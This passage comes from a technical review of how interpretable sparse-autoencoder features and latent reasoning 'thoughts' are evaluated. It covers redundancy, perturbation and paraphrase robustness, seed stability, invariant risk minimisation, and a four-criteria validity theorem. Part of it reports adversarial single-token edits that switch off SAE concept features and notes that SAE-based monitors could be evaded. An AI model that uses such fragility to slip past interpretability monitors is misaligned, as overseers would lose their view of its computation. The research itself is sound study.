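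The evidence on redundancy is stronger. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature. This ratio was above 1 in 71.5% of the SAEs.

Some of these duplicates are hard to spot from their activity because they fire on different inputs. In an SAE for the model Pythia-160M, one feature is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "its" and "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in a sample, but only 7 times together. Their decoder directions are still similar (cosine 0.74). When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations in contexts where neither feature was active, both raised the probability of the same next word by similar amounts.

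Feature sharding splits one concept across several features that fire in different contexts. For example, an SAE might have one feature for colour in descriptions of clothes and another for colour in descriptions of cars, with nearly the same decoder direction. Both would pass most of the usual checks, since each would look specific and sparse and neither would be dead. But removing colour from the model's computation would require finding every shard, and an explanation of a single output would mention only the shard for that context. Among pairs with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fired in largely separate places, so sharding could account for part of the redundancy but probably not most of it.

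## Stability under changes of input, setting and training run

If a feature detects colour only in descriptions of clothes, researchers can discover this limit only by changing the text. They have tested the stability of features under four main kinds of change: a small perturbation of the input, a rewording that keeps its meaning, a move to data from another source, and a new training run with a different seed. A feature can be stable under one kind of change and not another, so anyone who calls a feature stable has to specify the change. Minimality already limits how strongly a representation can respond to nuisances. Seddik and Fard use "stability" to mean invariance to the wording of an output.

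### Small perturbations

A common measure for small perturbations is the Lipschitz constant of the encoder f, the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. If L = 2, moving the input by 0.1 moves the representation by at most 0.2. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), who studied whether similar inputs get similar explanations, used a local version for a single input x:

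L(x) = max over x′ within distance ε of x of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The global and local constants can differ enormously. Suppose an encoder reads an object's hue on a scale from −1 (blue) to +1 (red) and outputs only the sign. Two hues on either side of zero can be arbitrarily close and still get opposite outputs, so no finite L works for the whole scale. At a hue of 0.8, the local constant is 0 for any ε below 0.8. The local constant is usually more informative, but finding it requires a search for the worst neighbour x′, and a search that misses this neighbour makes the encoder look more stable than it is.

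Both versions have two defects as scores for representations. An encoder that maps every picture to the same point is useless but gets the best possible score, L = 0. Rescaling also changes the score. If we multiply a representation by 0.001 and the next layer's weights by 1,000, the network's output stays the same, but L becomes a thousand times smaller. Dividing L by the typical distance between the representations of unrelated inputs removes the effect of scale and makes the constant encoder's score undefined (0/0) instead of perfect.

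A low L also conflicts with separability. Suppose two inputs at distance e differ in content, and we want their representations to be at least m apart. Then

m ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L·e, so L ≥ m/e

An encoder needs a Lipschitz constant L of at least 10 to map two hues that differ by 0.1 to representations a full unit apart. The problem is worse for text, because "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" differ by only one word. If an encoder separates these sentences, its Lipschitz constant must be large enough to also permit an equally large change in the representation after a harmless one-word edit. The representation should change a lot for some edits and hardly at all for others, but we can't tell which from the size of the edit.

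Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this difficulty by assuming that the difference in meaning between two texts is between L₁ and L₂ times the number of tokens (word pieces) that must be edited to turn one into the other. Adding the word "not" can reverse a text's meaning with very few edits, so the difference may exceed the upper limit. It may fall below the lower limit for a thorough paraphrase, which edits many tokens and barely changes the meaning.

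### What one token does to SAE features

Li and colleagues changed a single token in the input to Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models and compared the lists of most active SAE features before and after. When they chose the change to reduce the overlap as much as possible, the new list shared only about 20–30% of its entries with the original. Other changes nearly doubled the overlap with the list for an unrelated text. Single-token changes could also switch on or off over 60% of the individual features they selected, and about 90% when the aim was to switch them off.

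They blame the SAEs rather than the language models, because linear probes on the models' own activations still detected the general topic or tone of the texts. The probes' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. This comparison is somewhat lopsided, because the activations may have moved a good deal in directions that a probe for one broad property ignores.

Ordinary edits change the lists less. When a language model replaced one word with a synonym, the lists shared 66% to 73% of their entries on average, and none of the strongly active features that Li and colleagues had picked out switched off, so the turnover must be mostly among the weaker entries. That is reassuring for someone reading the top few features of a harmless text, but not for someone using SAE features to monitor users who may want to evade the monitor.

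The design of many SAEs makes some of this fragility unavoidable. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) assumes that trained SAEs have a finite Lipschitz constant. This is true of SAEs with a ReLU activation function, but not of the popular TopK design, which keeps the k highest scores for each input and sets the others to zero. Suppose k = 1 and two features score 1.00 and 0.99, so the code is (1.00, 0). If a change in the input raises the second score to 1.01, the code becomes (0, 1.01). The scores have moved by 0.02 and the code by 1.42, which is 71 times as far. This ratio grows without limit as the two scores get closer.

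SAEs with an L1 penalty have a related problem, which Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) analyse in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They consider the ideal code h for an input x, the one that minimises the reconstruction error plus the penalty for a fixed dictionary D. If two dictionary directions are nearly parallel, either can replace the other at almost no cost, so a small change in the input can shift the activity from one to the other. They add a squared penalty, which favours sharing the activity between the two:

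½‖x − Dh‖² + λ₁‖h‖₁ + λ₂‖h‖²

The ideal code then provably moves at most 1/√(8λ₂) times as far as the input. Raising λ₂ lowers this limit but also shrinks the code, so part of the gain in stability is only rescaling.

### Rewording

The texts that activate an SAE feature can't show where it should have fired and didn't. To find such failures, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) uses a language model to generate ten new passages similar to 15 that activate the feature. The model is given no description of the feature, because a vague description could itself cause failures. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

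In an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features examined had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages written by a language model, and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check whether the language model had written bad examples, human judges rated 62 passages on which a feature had failed to fire, mixed with genuine examples and unrelated texts. They found 79% of the passages where the feature had failed to fire indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones. The failures are therefore real, but they affect only about 6% of the clearly interpretable features.

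Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, probably because larger dictionaries contain more specialised features. A feature for mathematics may stop firing on algebra once the dictionary has a separate feature for algebra. Tian and colleagues excluded features that were too rare or that stopped firing on shortened text. This removed 51% of the features in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest, so the averages don't show how the typical feature of a very large dictionary behaves.

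Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured the sensitivity of features in TopK SAEs for GPT-2, which is how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. Features that fire at least half of the time almost always stayed active. For rarer features, which fire between 0.5% and 5% of the time, sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k, the number of features that can be active at once, rose from 32 to 128. Dictionary size made almost no difference.

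These results seem to contradict those of Tian and colleagues, who found that larger dictionaries lower sensitivity and that increasing the number of active features slightly raises it, but the SAE designs, models and tests all differ. The groups may also not be comparable across values of k, because raising k lets weak features fire more often. The 0.5–5% group at k = 128 may therefore include many features that almost never fired at k = 32.

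Huang and colleagues explain individual failures more convincingly. As in the example with scores of 1.00 and 0.99, a small change in scores can push a feature below the TopK cutoff. When they sorted active features by how far their scores lay above the cutoff, 94.1% of those closest to it dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Training the SAE to keep a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.8 percentage points, with little change in reconstruction.

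Some features should stop firing when the input is paraphrased, such as a feature for the word "watermelon" when the paraphrase says "fruit". *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3 27B, a sentence in Serbian and the same sentence in Russian share only about half of their active SAE features, although both are in Cyrillic script. This is instability if the features are supposed to represent meaning, but correct behavior if some of them are supposed to represent the language of the text.

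### Another environment

In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues introduced invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method that compares several environments, or datasets, to exclude spurious features. It looks for a representation Φ for which the same classifier w is the best possible in every environment:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w being optimal for Φ in each environment e

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and the loss must reward correct probabilities, not only correct answers.

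In a modified version of the coloured-shapes example, the label matches the shape in only 75% of the pictures in each collection, but matches the colour in 90% of one collection and 80% of the other. Ordinary training produces a classifier that uses colour, because colour is more accurate. But a red object has the label +1 with probability 0.9 in the first collection and 0.8 in the second, so no single classifier based on colour is optimal in both. The corresponding probability for shape is 0.75 in both, so IRM produces a classifier that uses shape.

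Arjovsky and colleagues ran this experiment with coloured handwritten digits. In the test set, the colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training scored 17% and IRM scored 67%. The best classifier that ignores colour would score 75%. To make the problem manageable, they replaced the condition on w with a penalty that is zero if slightly rescaling the classifier's output would not reduce the loss in any environment.

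IRM is easy to defeat by adding spurious features. Suppose the pictures also have a texture that agrees with the label 80% of the time in the first collection and 90% in the second, the reverse of colour, and is otherwise independent of colour. In both collections, colour and texture are then both right in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the pictures, both wrong in 2%, and disagree in 26%, so their sum has an invariant relation to the label. A classifier that follows colour and texture when they agree, and shape when they disagree, is right 91.5% of the time, so IRM selects it over shape alone. Its accuracy falls to about 15% in a new collection where colour and texture each agree with the label only 10% of the time.

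Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved in 2020 that, in a linear model, IRM needs more environments than spurious features. The example has two of each, so it does not meet this condition. They also showed that a non-linear predictor can come very close to satisfying IRM on the training environments and still behave like an ordinarily trained predictor on data that differ enough from those environments. Kamath and colleagues found in 2021 that the penalty version of IRM can do worse than ordinary training even on simple problems modelled on the coloured digits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods across seven image datasets and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as IRM and its competitors.

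A genuine feature can also fail the test. If the annotators of the second collection were more careful, and its labels matched the shape in 95% of cases instead of 75%, shape would no longer have the same relation to the label in both collections. A representation can also pass the test without discarding anything. In the original example, where the label always equals the shape, the best classifier for the pair (s, c) uses s and not c in every collection, so the pair satisfies IRM's condition even though it still contains the colour. IRM stabilises a prediction, which may be enough for a user of the classifier, but someone who wants to interpret the representation learns little from it about the individual features.

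### Another training run

Retraining an SAE on the same inputs with a new seed produces a different dictionary. The order of the entries is arbitrary, so comparing two dictionaries requires matching their features first. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, pairs the features one to one to maximize total cosine similarity. A simpler method matches each feature to its most similar counterpart in the other dictionary, even if several features share it. Most researchers count two features as the same if the cosine between their decoder directions is at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but it is far above the cosine of about 0.04 that is typical of two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small.

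Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied a stricter version. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner when matched by encoder and by decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with 32,000 features trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%, and even with nine training runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others.

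Features without a partner can still be interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic explanation predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865. The most similar feature in the other SAE had a similarity of only about 0.10, so someone who trained only that SAE would not have known that this feature could be learned.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the stability of each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2, and counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match for each feature. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs, but about half of the features recurred in nearly every run, 8% to 10% recurred in almost none, and relatively few were near the middle.

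A reappearance rate of 75% and a shared fraction of 30% are not directly comparable, because the two groups used different models, dictionary sizes and criteria. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions, and requiring the encoder to match too can greatly reduce the number of matches. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) report that nearly 10% of the features in their ordinary TopK SAEs matched by decoder, but fewer than 2% matched by both decoder and encoder. The choice of matching algorithm matters less. In the GPT-2 experiment, the two methods agreed on about 98% of the matched features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched features in an image model's SAEs by their directions and by the images that activate them, and both gave the same ranking of SAE designs.

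Gerasimov and colleagues also removed random groups of features and found that removing stable ones damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing unstable ones. This was true even though they removed four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for stable features firing about 2.4 times as often. In the automatic explanations of the features, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

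### Different features, same subspace

Two runs can disagree about every feature and still agree about the space that the features occupy. Take a dictionary with the three directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Let the directions of another be the columns of I − (2/3)J, where I is the identity matrix and every entry of J is 1:

(1/3, −2/3, −2/3), (−2/3, 1/3, −2/3), (−2/3, −2/3, 1/3)

Each column has length one, because 1/9 + 4/9 + 4/9 = 1, and any two are perpendicular, because −2/9 − 2/9 + 4/9 = 0. Both dictionaries therefore span the whole three-dimensional space. But the cosine between a direction from one dictionary and a direction from the other is 1/3 or −2/3. No pair reaches 0.7, even if we ignore the sign, so by a matching test the two dictionaries would have nothing in common.

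Comparing the subspaces directly can detect this kind of agreement. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model of protein structure, uses the average squared cosine of the principal angles, which are the angles between the two subspaces' directions when those directions are paired as closely as possible. The score stays at 1.00 under any rotation within the subspace. For two random subspaces, it is roughly their dimension divided by the dimension of the full space, so eight directions in 384 dimensions would score about 0.02 by chance. In the three-dimensional example, a score of 1 is not evidence of agreement, because any three independent directions span the whole space.

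In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one run lie in roughly the same subspace as those of another. The effective dimension of this subspace was between 450 and 500 out of 768, which is smaller than the roughly 620 for stable features but still large. A random 500-dimensional subspace would capture 65% of the variance of an average direction, so the agreement between runs is less surprising than the phrase "reproducible subspace" suggests.

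Gerasimov and colleagues provide clearer support with a synthetic experiment. They created 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and the other 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the runs agreed on the plane itself far better than chance. This shows that crowding many features into a few dimensions is enough to produce instability. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

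Spanning the same space doesn't make two dictionaries equally good. To represent (1, 0, 0), the first dictionary in the example needs one coefficient of size 1. The second needs 1/3, −2/3 and −2/3, with a total size of 5/3. (An SAE couldn't use the negative coefficients, but extra directions with the opposite signs would do the same job.) If most of the data lie along the three axes, an L1 penalty favours the first dictionary. A TopK SAE that can use three entries at a time has no reason to prefer either. This may be why SAEs with an L1 penalty are so much more stable in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison:

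| SAE design | Active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The L1 penalty also gives the worst reconstruction in the table, so the extra stability isn't free.

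### When the most important features are the least stable

The features whose individual removal most harms a model's predictions can be unstable, which is an important exception to the finding that stable features contribute most. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Four other models showed the same pattern.

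All five have activations that vary mostly along one direction, which accounts for over 93% of the variance. This variance comes from a few enormous values that appear at certain positions in a text, largely regardless of what the text is about. Call this direction p, and let q be any direction perpendicular to it. An SAE can represent p with one feature or with two, along p + q and p − q, which sum to 2p. TopK training doesn't favor one feature over two if the SAE has active features to spare, and q can be almost anything, so the result differs from run to run. Removing one of the two features then leaves an unwanted q in the reconstruction, which worsens the model's predictions and makes the feature look important.

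Delisle and Tan tested this explanation in two ways. First, they added a small L1 penalty to the TopK objective in GPT-2, which raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 6% to 95% with almost no change in reconstruction. Second, they trained the SAE on activations without the dominant direction and added that direction back afterwards, which raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

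This is compatible with the earlier result, even though both groups studied GPT-2. The features that represent the dominant direction make up only about 1% of the dictionary, so a random group contains few of them. Across all features, importance and reproducibility have a weak positive correlation. The exception still matters in practice, because researchers who trace a computation usually start with the features ranked most important.

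### Sparsity and training length

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds and counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion tokens, 64% of the features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128 and only 3% with 256. Most features in the 256 setting never fired, but only about 16% of those that did were stable. Activations in this model have 512 dimensions, so sparsity hardly restricts an SAE that can use 256 features at once, and it is not surprising that different runs find different solutions.

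Longer training made features more stable, except with 256 active features. With 64 active features, among the features that Lim and colleagues could clearly classify as stable or unstable, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. But longer training didn't eliminate unstable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, where the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, even after ten billion tokens.

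Reconstruction improves well before features settle, so it is a poor guide to whether they have. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was close to the reference at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of the features matched it under a strict criterion. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. They also prove that the features of the smaller run converge to those of the larger one as the data for both increases, provided that training finds the best solution and that this solution is unique apart from the order of the features. The experiments with different seeds cast doubt on this uniqueness, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that more data will eventually produce agreement.

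A penalty on the SAE's weights seems to help much more. Jedryszek and Crook report that it raised the share of live features that three runs strictly shared from under 2% to about 35%. It also killed most of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 features in the setting they used for steering. There, 35% is about 600 features, compared with at most 330 without the penalty, so the number of shared features came closer to doubling, even though their share rose more than tenfold. The surviving features were also better for steering, with a success rate of 13.0% against 6.3%, counting only features for which a language model could write an explanation. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller SAE would achieve much of the same effect, but they didn't test this.

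### Is a stable feature a true one?

A plausible explanation is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, automatic explanations of the resulting features scored about as well as explanations of features from the trained models.

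The explanations could still be accurate, because a random network passes on information about which words it received. "Fires on the word 'the'", for example, correctly describes a feature that does so. When Heap and colleagues destroyed this information by giving every occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell almost to chance. The random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas the trained models' features became more varied in later layers. More demanding tests do distinguish trained networks from random ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of SAE tests, reports that SAEs for a trained Pythia model did much better than those for a random one on most tests that use labelled concepts.

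Stability across seeds also helps distinguish the features of a trained network from those of a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, while many explanations still scored highly. Because few features of a random network recur across seeds, recurrence is good evidence that a feature depends on something the model learned.

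A feature that recurs across training runs isn't necessarily one of the model's own units, because a method with a consistent bias makes the same mistake in every run. For example, a sparsity penalty that merges "red" and "square" into one entry would do so whatever the seed. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, doesn't use a seed, so it finds the same directions every time, even in a random network. The single feature that represents the dominant direction in some SAEs also recurs in every run, although it carries little information about the text.

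Reproducibility can come from the experimental set-up. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in this widely used collection started from the same seed, which probably explains part of the success some earlier studies had in matching features across layers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a baseline of SAEs whose encoder or decoder is frozen at its random starting values. With a fixed seed, a frozen decoder would be identical in every run without having learned anything. Lim and colleagues varied the seed but showed every SAE the same data in the same order, which they note probably made the features easier to match.

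An unstable feature can still be real. Gerasimov and colleagues put 20 features in a plane in their synthetic experiment, but no single SAE could be relied on to find them. In that case, it is better to report the plane than the individual features.

Lim and colleagues offer some evidence that matches between real features are not just geometric coincidences. They were surprised to find that features in crowded parts of the dictionary were more likely to recur, because crowding should leave more room for arbitrary choices. They therefore checked when the matched features fire. The median correlation between the activity of a stable feature and that of its match was 0.90, while the second-best match showed almost no correlation. Two features that fire on the same tokens could still affect the model's output differently, and testing this would require intervening on both.

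## Whether the four criteria are independent of one another

A feature can recur in every training run and still have no effect on the model's output, so stability doesn't imply causality. Whether other implications hold between the criteria depends on how one defines them. Seddik and Fard chose one definition of each and proved that none of the four follows from the other three. Their proof holds for those definitions, but some of them have little in common with the criteria of the same name in earlier sections.

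### Valid thoughts

Language models usually work through hard questions by writing out intermediate steps. In latent reasoning, the model computes vectors, called latent thoughts, and feeds them back into itself in place of written words. One such method, Coconut, uses the model's last hidden state at one position as the input at the next. Developers hope that a few vectors can represent the content of a long written argument.

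Let x be a question, u the text that the model has written so far, and v any text that may follow. The question and the text so far form a context, and a rule g assigns a thought T to every context. Seddik and Fard call a set of thoughts valid if it meets two conditions. The substitution condition is that replacing u with its thought doesn't change the probability of any continuation:

P(v | x, u) = P(v | x, T)

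The matching condition is that two contexts have the same thought exactly when they induce the same distribution. It applies separately to questions the model hasn't begun to answer and to finished answers. For a question, the distribution covers all the texts the model might write in reply. A finished answer has only one meaning, so matching requires exactly one thought for each meaning.

Their example is the question "Is 13 prime, and why?" One answer explains that no integer from 2 to 12 divides 13, and another that 13 has no divisors except 1 and itself. Both have the same meaning, so they must share a thought. The false answer that 13 is divisible by 3 needs a different thought. Y here is the text the model generates, whether right or wrong, so a model that relies on the colour shortcut could have valid thoughts about colour.

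### The four definitions

Causality is the substitution condition itself.

Minimality is a form of the information bottleneck. The thought must minimise I(X;T), its information about the question, while keeping I(T;Y), its information about the answer, at or above a threshold I₀. If a remark about *Hamlet* comes before the question about 13 and doesn't affect the answer, the thought should omit it.

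Separability applies to contexts whose answers differ in meaning. Some projection φ must place their thoughts more than a margin δ apart:

d(φ(T₁), φ(T₂)) > δ, with δ ≥ 0

The projection must be linear and not lengthen any vector. Otherwise, it could make the distance between any two distinct thoughts arbitrarily large.

Stability has two parts. Lexical invariance means that answers with the same meaning have the same thought, at least approximately, however the model words them. Recoverability, which Seddik and Fard call mode collapse resistance, means that some function q can read the probabilities of the possible meanings from the thought of the question:

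q(T_x) = P(meaning | x)

If the model answers "yes" in 80% of its attempts and "no" in the rest, the thought must contain both possibilities and their odds.

### The theorem

Seddik and Fard prove that a set of thoughts is valid if and only if it has all four properties. They assume that there are finitely many possible questions, that I₀ has its highest attainable value, I(X;Y), and that lexical invariance holds exactly. The proof that the four properties imply validity goes as follows:

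1. Causality and the substitution condition are the same equation.
2. For finished answers, separability gives different meanings different thoughts, and lexical invariance gives equal meanings the same thought. Together they give the matching condition.
3. For questions, a thought that meets the highest threshold carries everything that the question reveals about the answer. Two questions with the same thought must therefore induce the same distribution of answers.
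4. It remains to show that questions with the same distribution share a thought. Let W be the distribution itself, treated as a representation of the question. W also meets the threshold, so a minimal T satisfies I(X;T) ≤ I(X;W). Both are functions of the question, so this means H(T) ≤ H(W). But W can be computed from T, by step 3, and any further detail in T would make H(T) larger than H(W). So T contains no further detail.

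Conversely, validity implies all four properties, but it guarantees separability only with a margin of zero. If every thought is shrunk and the model undoes the change, the thoughts remain valid but are closer together, so validity cannot guarantee any positive margin. For questions, the proof that validity implies the four properties also requires the model's answer to follow from a deterministic rule, such as always taking the most probable next word.

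The proof doesn't use recoverability, because step 3 already implies it. A thought that determines the probability of every answer text also determines the probability of every meaning. Recoverability, which is half of the stability criterion, is therefore redundant at the highest threshold. It contradicts minimality at a threshold of zero, because the minimal thought is then the same for every question and can't be used to tell which questions have more uncertain answers.

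### Four ways to fail exactly one criterion

To prove independence, Seddik and Fard start from a toy model that has all four properties and change its thoughts in four ways. A small version of this model answers "Yes" or "No" to four equally common questions, two wordings of "Is 13 prime?" and two of "Is 21 prime?" Its thought lists the probabilities of the two meanings, (0.8, 0.2) for 13 and (0.3, 0.7) for 21. The model picks a meaning with these probabilities and adds a trailing space half the time. After it answers, the thought is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the model stops.

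| Change | One wording of "Is 13 prime?" | After "Yes" | After "Yes" and a space | After "No" | Criterion that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.8, 0.2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | none |
| Swap the coordinates | (0.2, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | causality |
| Append a code for the question | (0.8, 0.2, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | minimality |
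| Merge all finished answers | (0.8, 0.2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | separability |
| Flag a trailing space | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | stability |

Swapping the coordinates loses no information and changes no distances, so the representation still meets the minimality, separability and stability criteria. It fails causality because the model still treats the first number as the probability of "yes". The model answers "yes" 80% of the time when it reads the question, but only 20% of the time when it receives the swapped thought.

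The appended code identifies which of the four questions someone asked. The original thought holds 1 bit about the question, enough to distinguish 13 from 21, and the code raises this to 2 bits without adding information about the answer. Causality holds because the model ignores the code, and stability holds because the code is set to zero once the model has written something.

Giving every finished answer the same thought, (0, 0), makes "Yes" and "No" indistinguishable, which violates separability at any margin. Causality still holds because nothing follows a finished answer, so the change can't affect what comes next. Lexical invariance holds trivially because all answers share a thought. Minimality is unaffected because it applies only to the thoughts of the questions, which don't change.

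Minimality also still holds, because a question has no answer text yet and its flag is always 0. Causality and separability hold too, since the model's output doesn't depend on the flag and a projection can drop it. But "Yes" now has two thoughts, depending on the space, and a larger flag value could put them arbitrarily far apart.

This proves independence for the definitions as they stand, but a flag for a trailing space is the kind of surplus one would expect minimality to exclude. The definitions allow it only because Seddik and Fard apply minimality to questions and not to finished answers. If we applied it to finished answers too, with the meaning as the label and the threshold again at its maximum, a sufficient thought would have to differ between answers with different meanings, and a minimal one would have to be the same for all answers with the same meaning. Separability with zero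 margin and lexical invariance would both follow, leaving only causality and minimality as independent criteria.

The merged answers likewise depend on the model having nothing left to write. If two half-finished texts for the same question lead to different continuations, causality requires their thoughts to differ, because the same thought would produce the same continuations. Causality therefore implies some separability until the answer is finished.

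If the conversation continued after the answer, causality and stability could conflict. For example, a user might ask the model to repeat its last answer word for word. The thought would then have to preserve the wording to satisfy causality and discard it to satisfy lexical invariance. Seddik and Fard show that one model can have all four properties, but their example ends with the answer.

### Distinct thoughts and disentangled factors

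Validity depends only on which thoughts are equal and on the model's ability to use them. A valid set of thoughts remains valid if we relabel the thoughts in any one-to-one way and let the model undo the relabelling. So validity can't guarantee any property that such a relabelling destroys, including disentanglement.

Suppose a model captions pictures of the coloured shapes, naming both the shape and the colour. The pair (s, c), the mixture (2s+c, s+2c) and the recoding (s·c, c) all give the four kinds of picture four different vectors. Any of these, or just the numbers 1 to 4, could be part of a valid set of thoughts for a model that can decode it. Separability with zero margin excludes none of them because it requires only distinct points, and minimality excludes none because a reversible recoding doesn't change mutual information.

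Achille and Soatto note that any one-to-one map preserves their conditions of sufficiency, minimality and invariance to nuisances, so many representations meet all three equally well. They add disentanglement to choose among these representations, but they define it as statistical independence of the coordinates, which would favour the recoding (s·c, c) over the true factors.

Minimality can detect mixing if we apply it to each coordinate separately, with a single factor as the label. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, build their definition of disentanglement on this idea. A coordinate is minimal for a factor if everything it reveals about the input is information about that factor:

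I(coordinate; X) = I(coordinate; factor)

A representation is disentangled if each factor has its own part of the representation, which is both minimal and sufficient for it. For shape, the first coordinates of the three representations score as follows:

| First coordinate | Bits about the picture | Bits about the shape | Sufficient for shape? | Minimal for shape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
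| 2s+c | 1.469 | 1 | yes | no |
| s·c | 0.469 | 0 | no | no |

The correlation between shape and colour is not a problem here, because the coordinate s carries 0.531 bits about colour, no more than shape itself carries. Almudévar and Ortega prove in general that a minimal coordinate gives no further information about the other factors, or about nuisances, once its own factor is known.

They describe minimality as equivalent to these two kinds of invariance, but their theorem proves only one direction. Suppose shape, colour and brightness were independent coin tosses, each coded as +1 or −1. A coordinate could then record the shape together with the product of colour and brightness. Given the shape, this product reveals nothing about colour alone or brightness alone, but it still adds a full bit of surplus information. Minimality is therefore the stricter test, and they cite such joint effects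 as a reason to prefer it.

With this definition, separability is no longer an independent criterion, because it consists of minimality and sufficiency for each factor. However, the definition requires accurate labels for every factor. If the shape labels were correct for only 75% of the pictures, the coordinate s would still hold 1 bit about the picture but only 0.189 bits about the label. It would then fail the test, even though no coordinate could represent the shape better.

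### Substitution is not proof of use

In the earlier experiments on causality, a feature passed if changing it changed the output. Seddik and Fard's test instead requires the output to stay the same when a thought replaces a text. Passing shows that the whole thought can substitute for the text, which is what developers of latent reasoning want to know, but it doesn't show that the model uses any particular part of the thought. Seddik and Fard prove that a representation still meets the causality criterion when it gains coordinates that the model ignores, such as the code for the question. Similarly, if a network represents a picture as (s, c) and reads only s, the pair passes a substitution test even though c has no effect.

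A thought can pass the test even if it has no content, because the question stays in the context when the thought replaces the written steps. If the model's answer depends only on the question and not on those steps, any vector that also has no effect on the answer can replace them.

### Wording of the answer, wording of the question

Lexical invariance concerns different wordings of an answer, so it doesn't limit how far the thought moves when the question changes slightly. The thoughts of nearly identical questions could lie at random points across the whole space and still be valid, provided that the model could decode them. Validity doesn't involve distances, so it can't by itself create a conflict between a large margin and a small Lipschitz constant. But that conflict would arise in any real system that has to tolerate noise.

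Stability can also mean that irrelevant changes to the input don't change the representation. Achille and Soatto's theorem about nuisances shows that, for sufficient representations, stability in this sense isn't independent of minimality. Similarly, in Seddik and Fard's framework, two wordings of a question that induce the same distribution of answers must share a thought. This follows from minimality and doesn't require the stability criterion.

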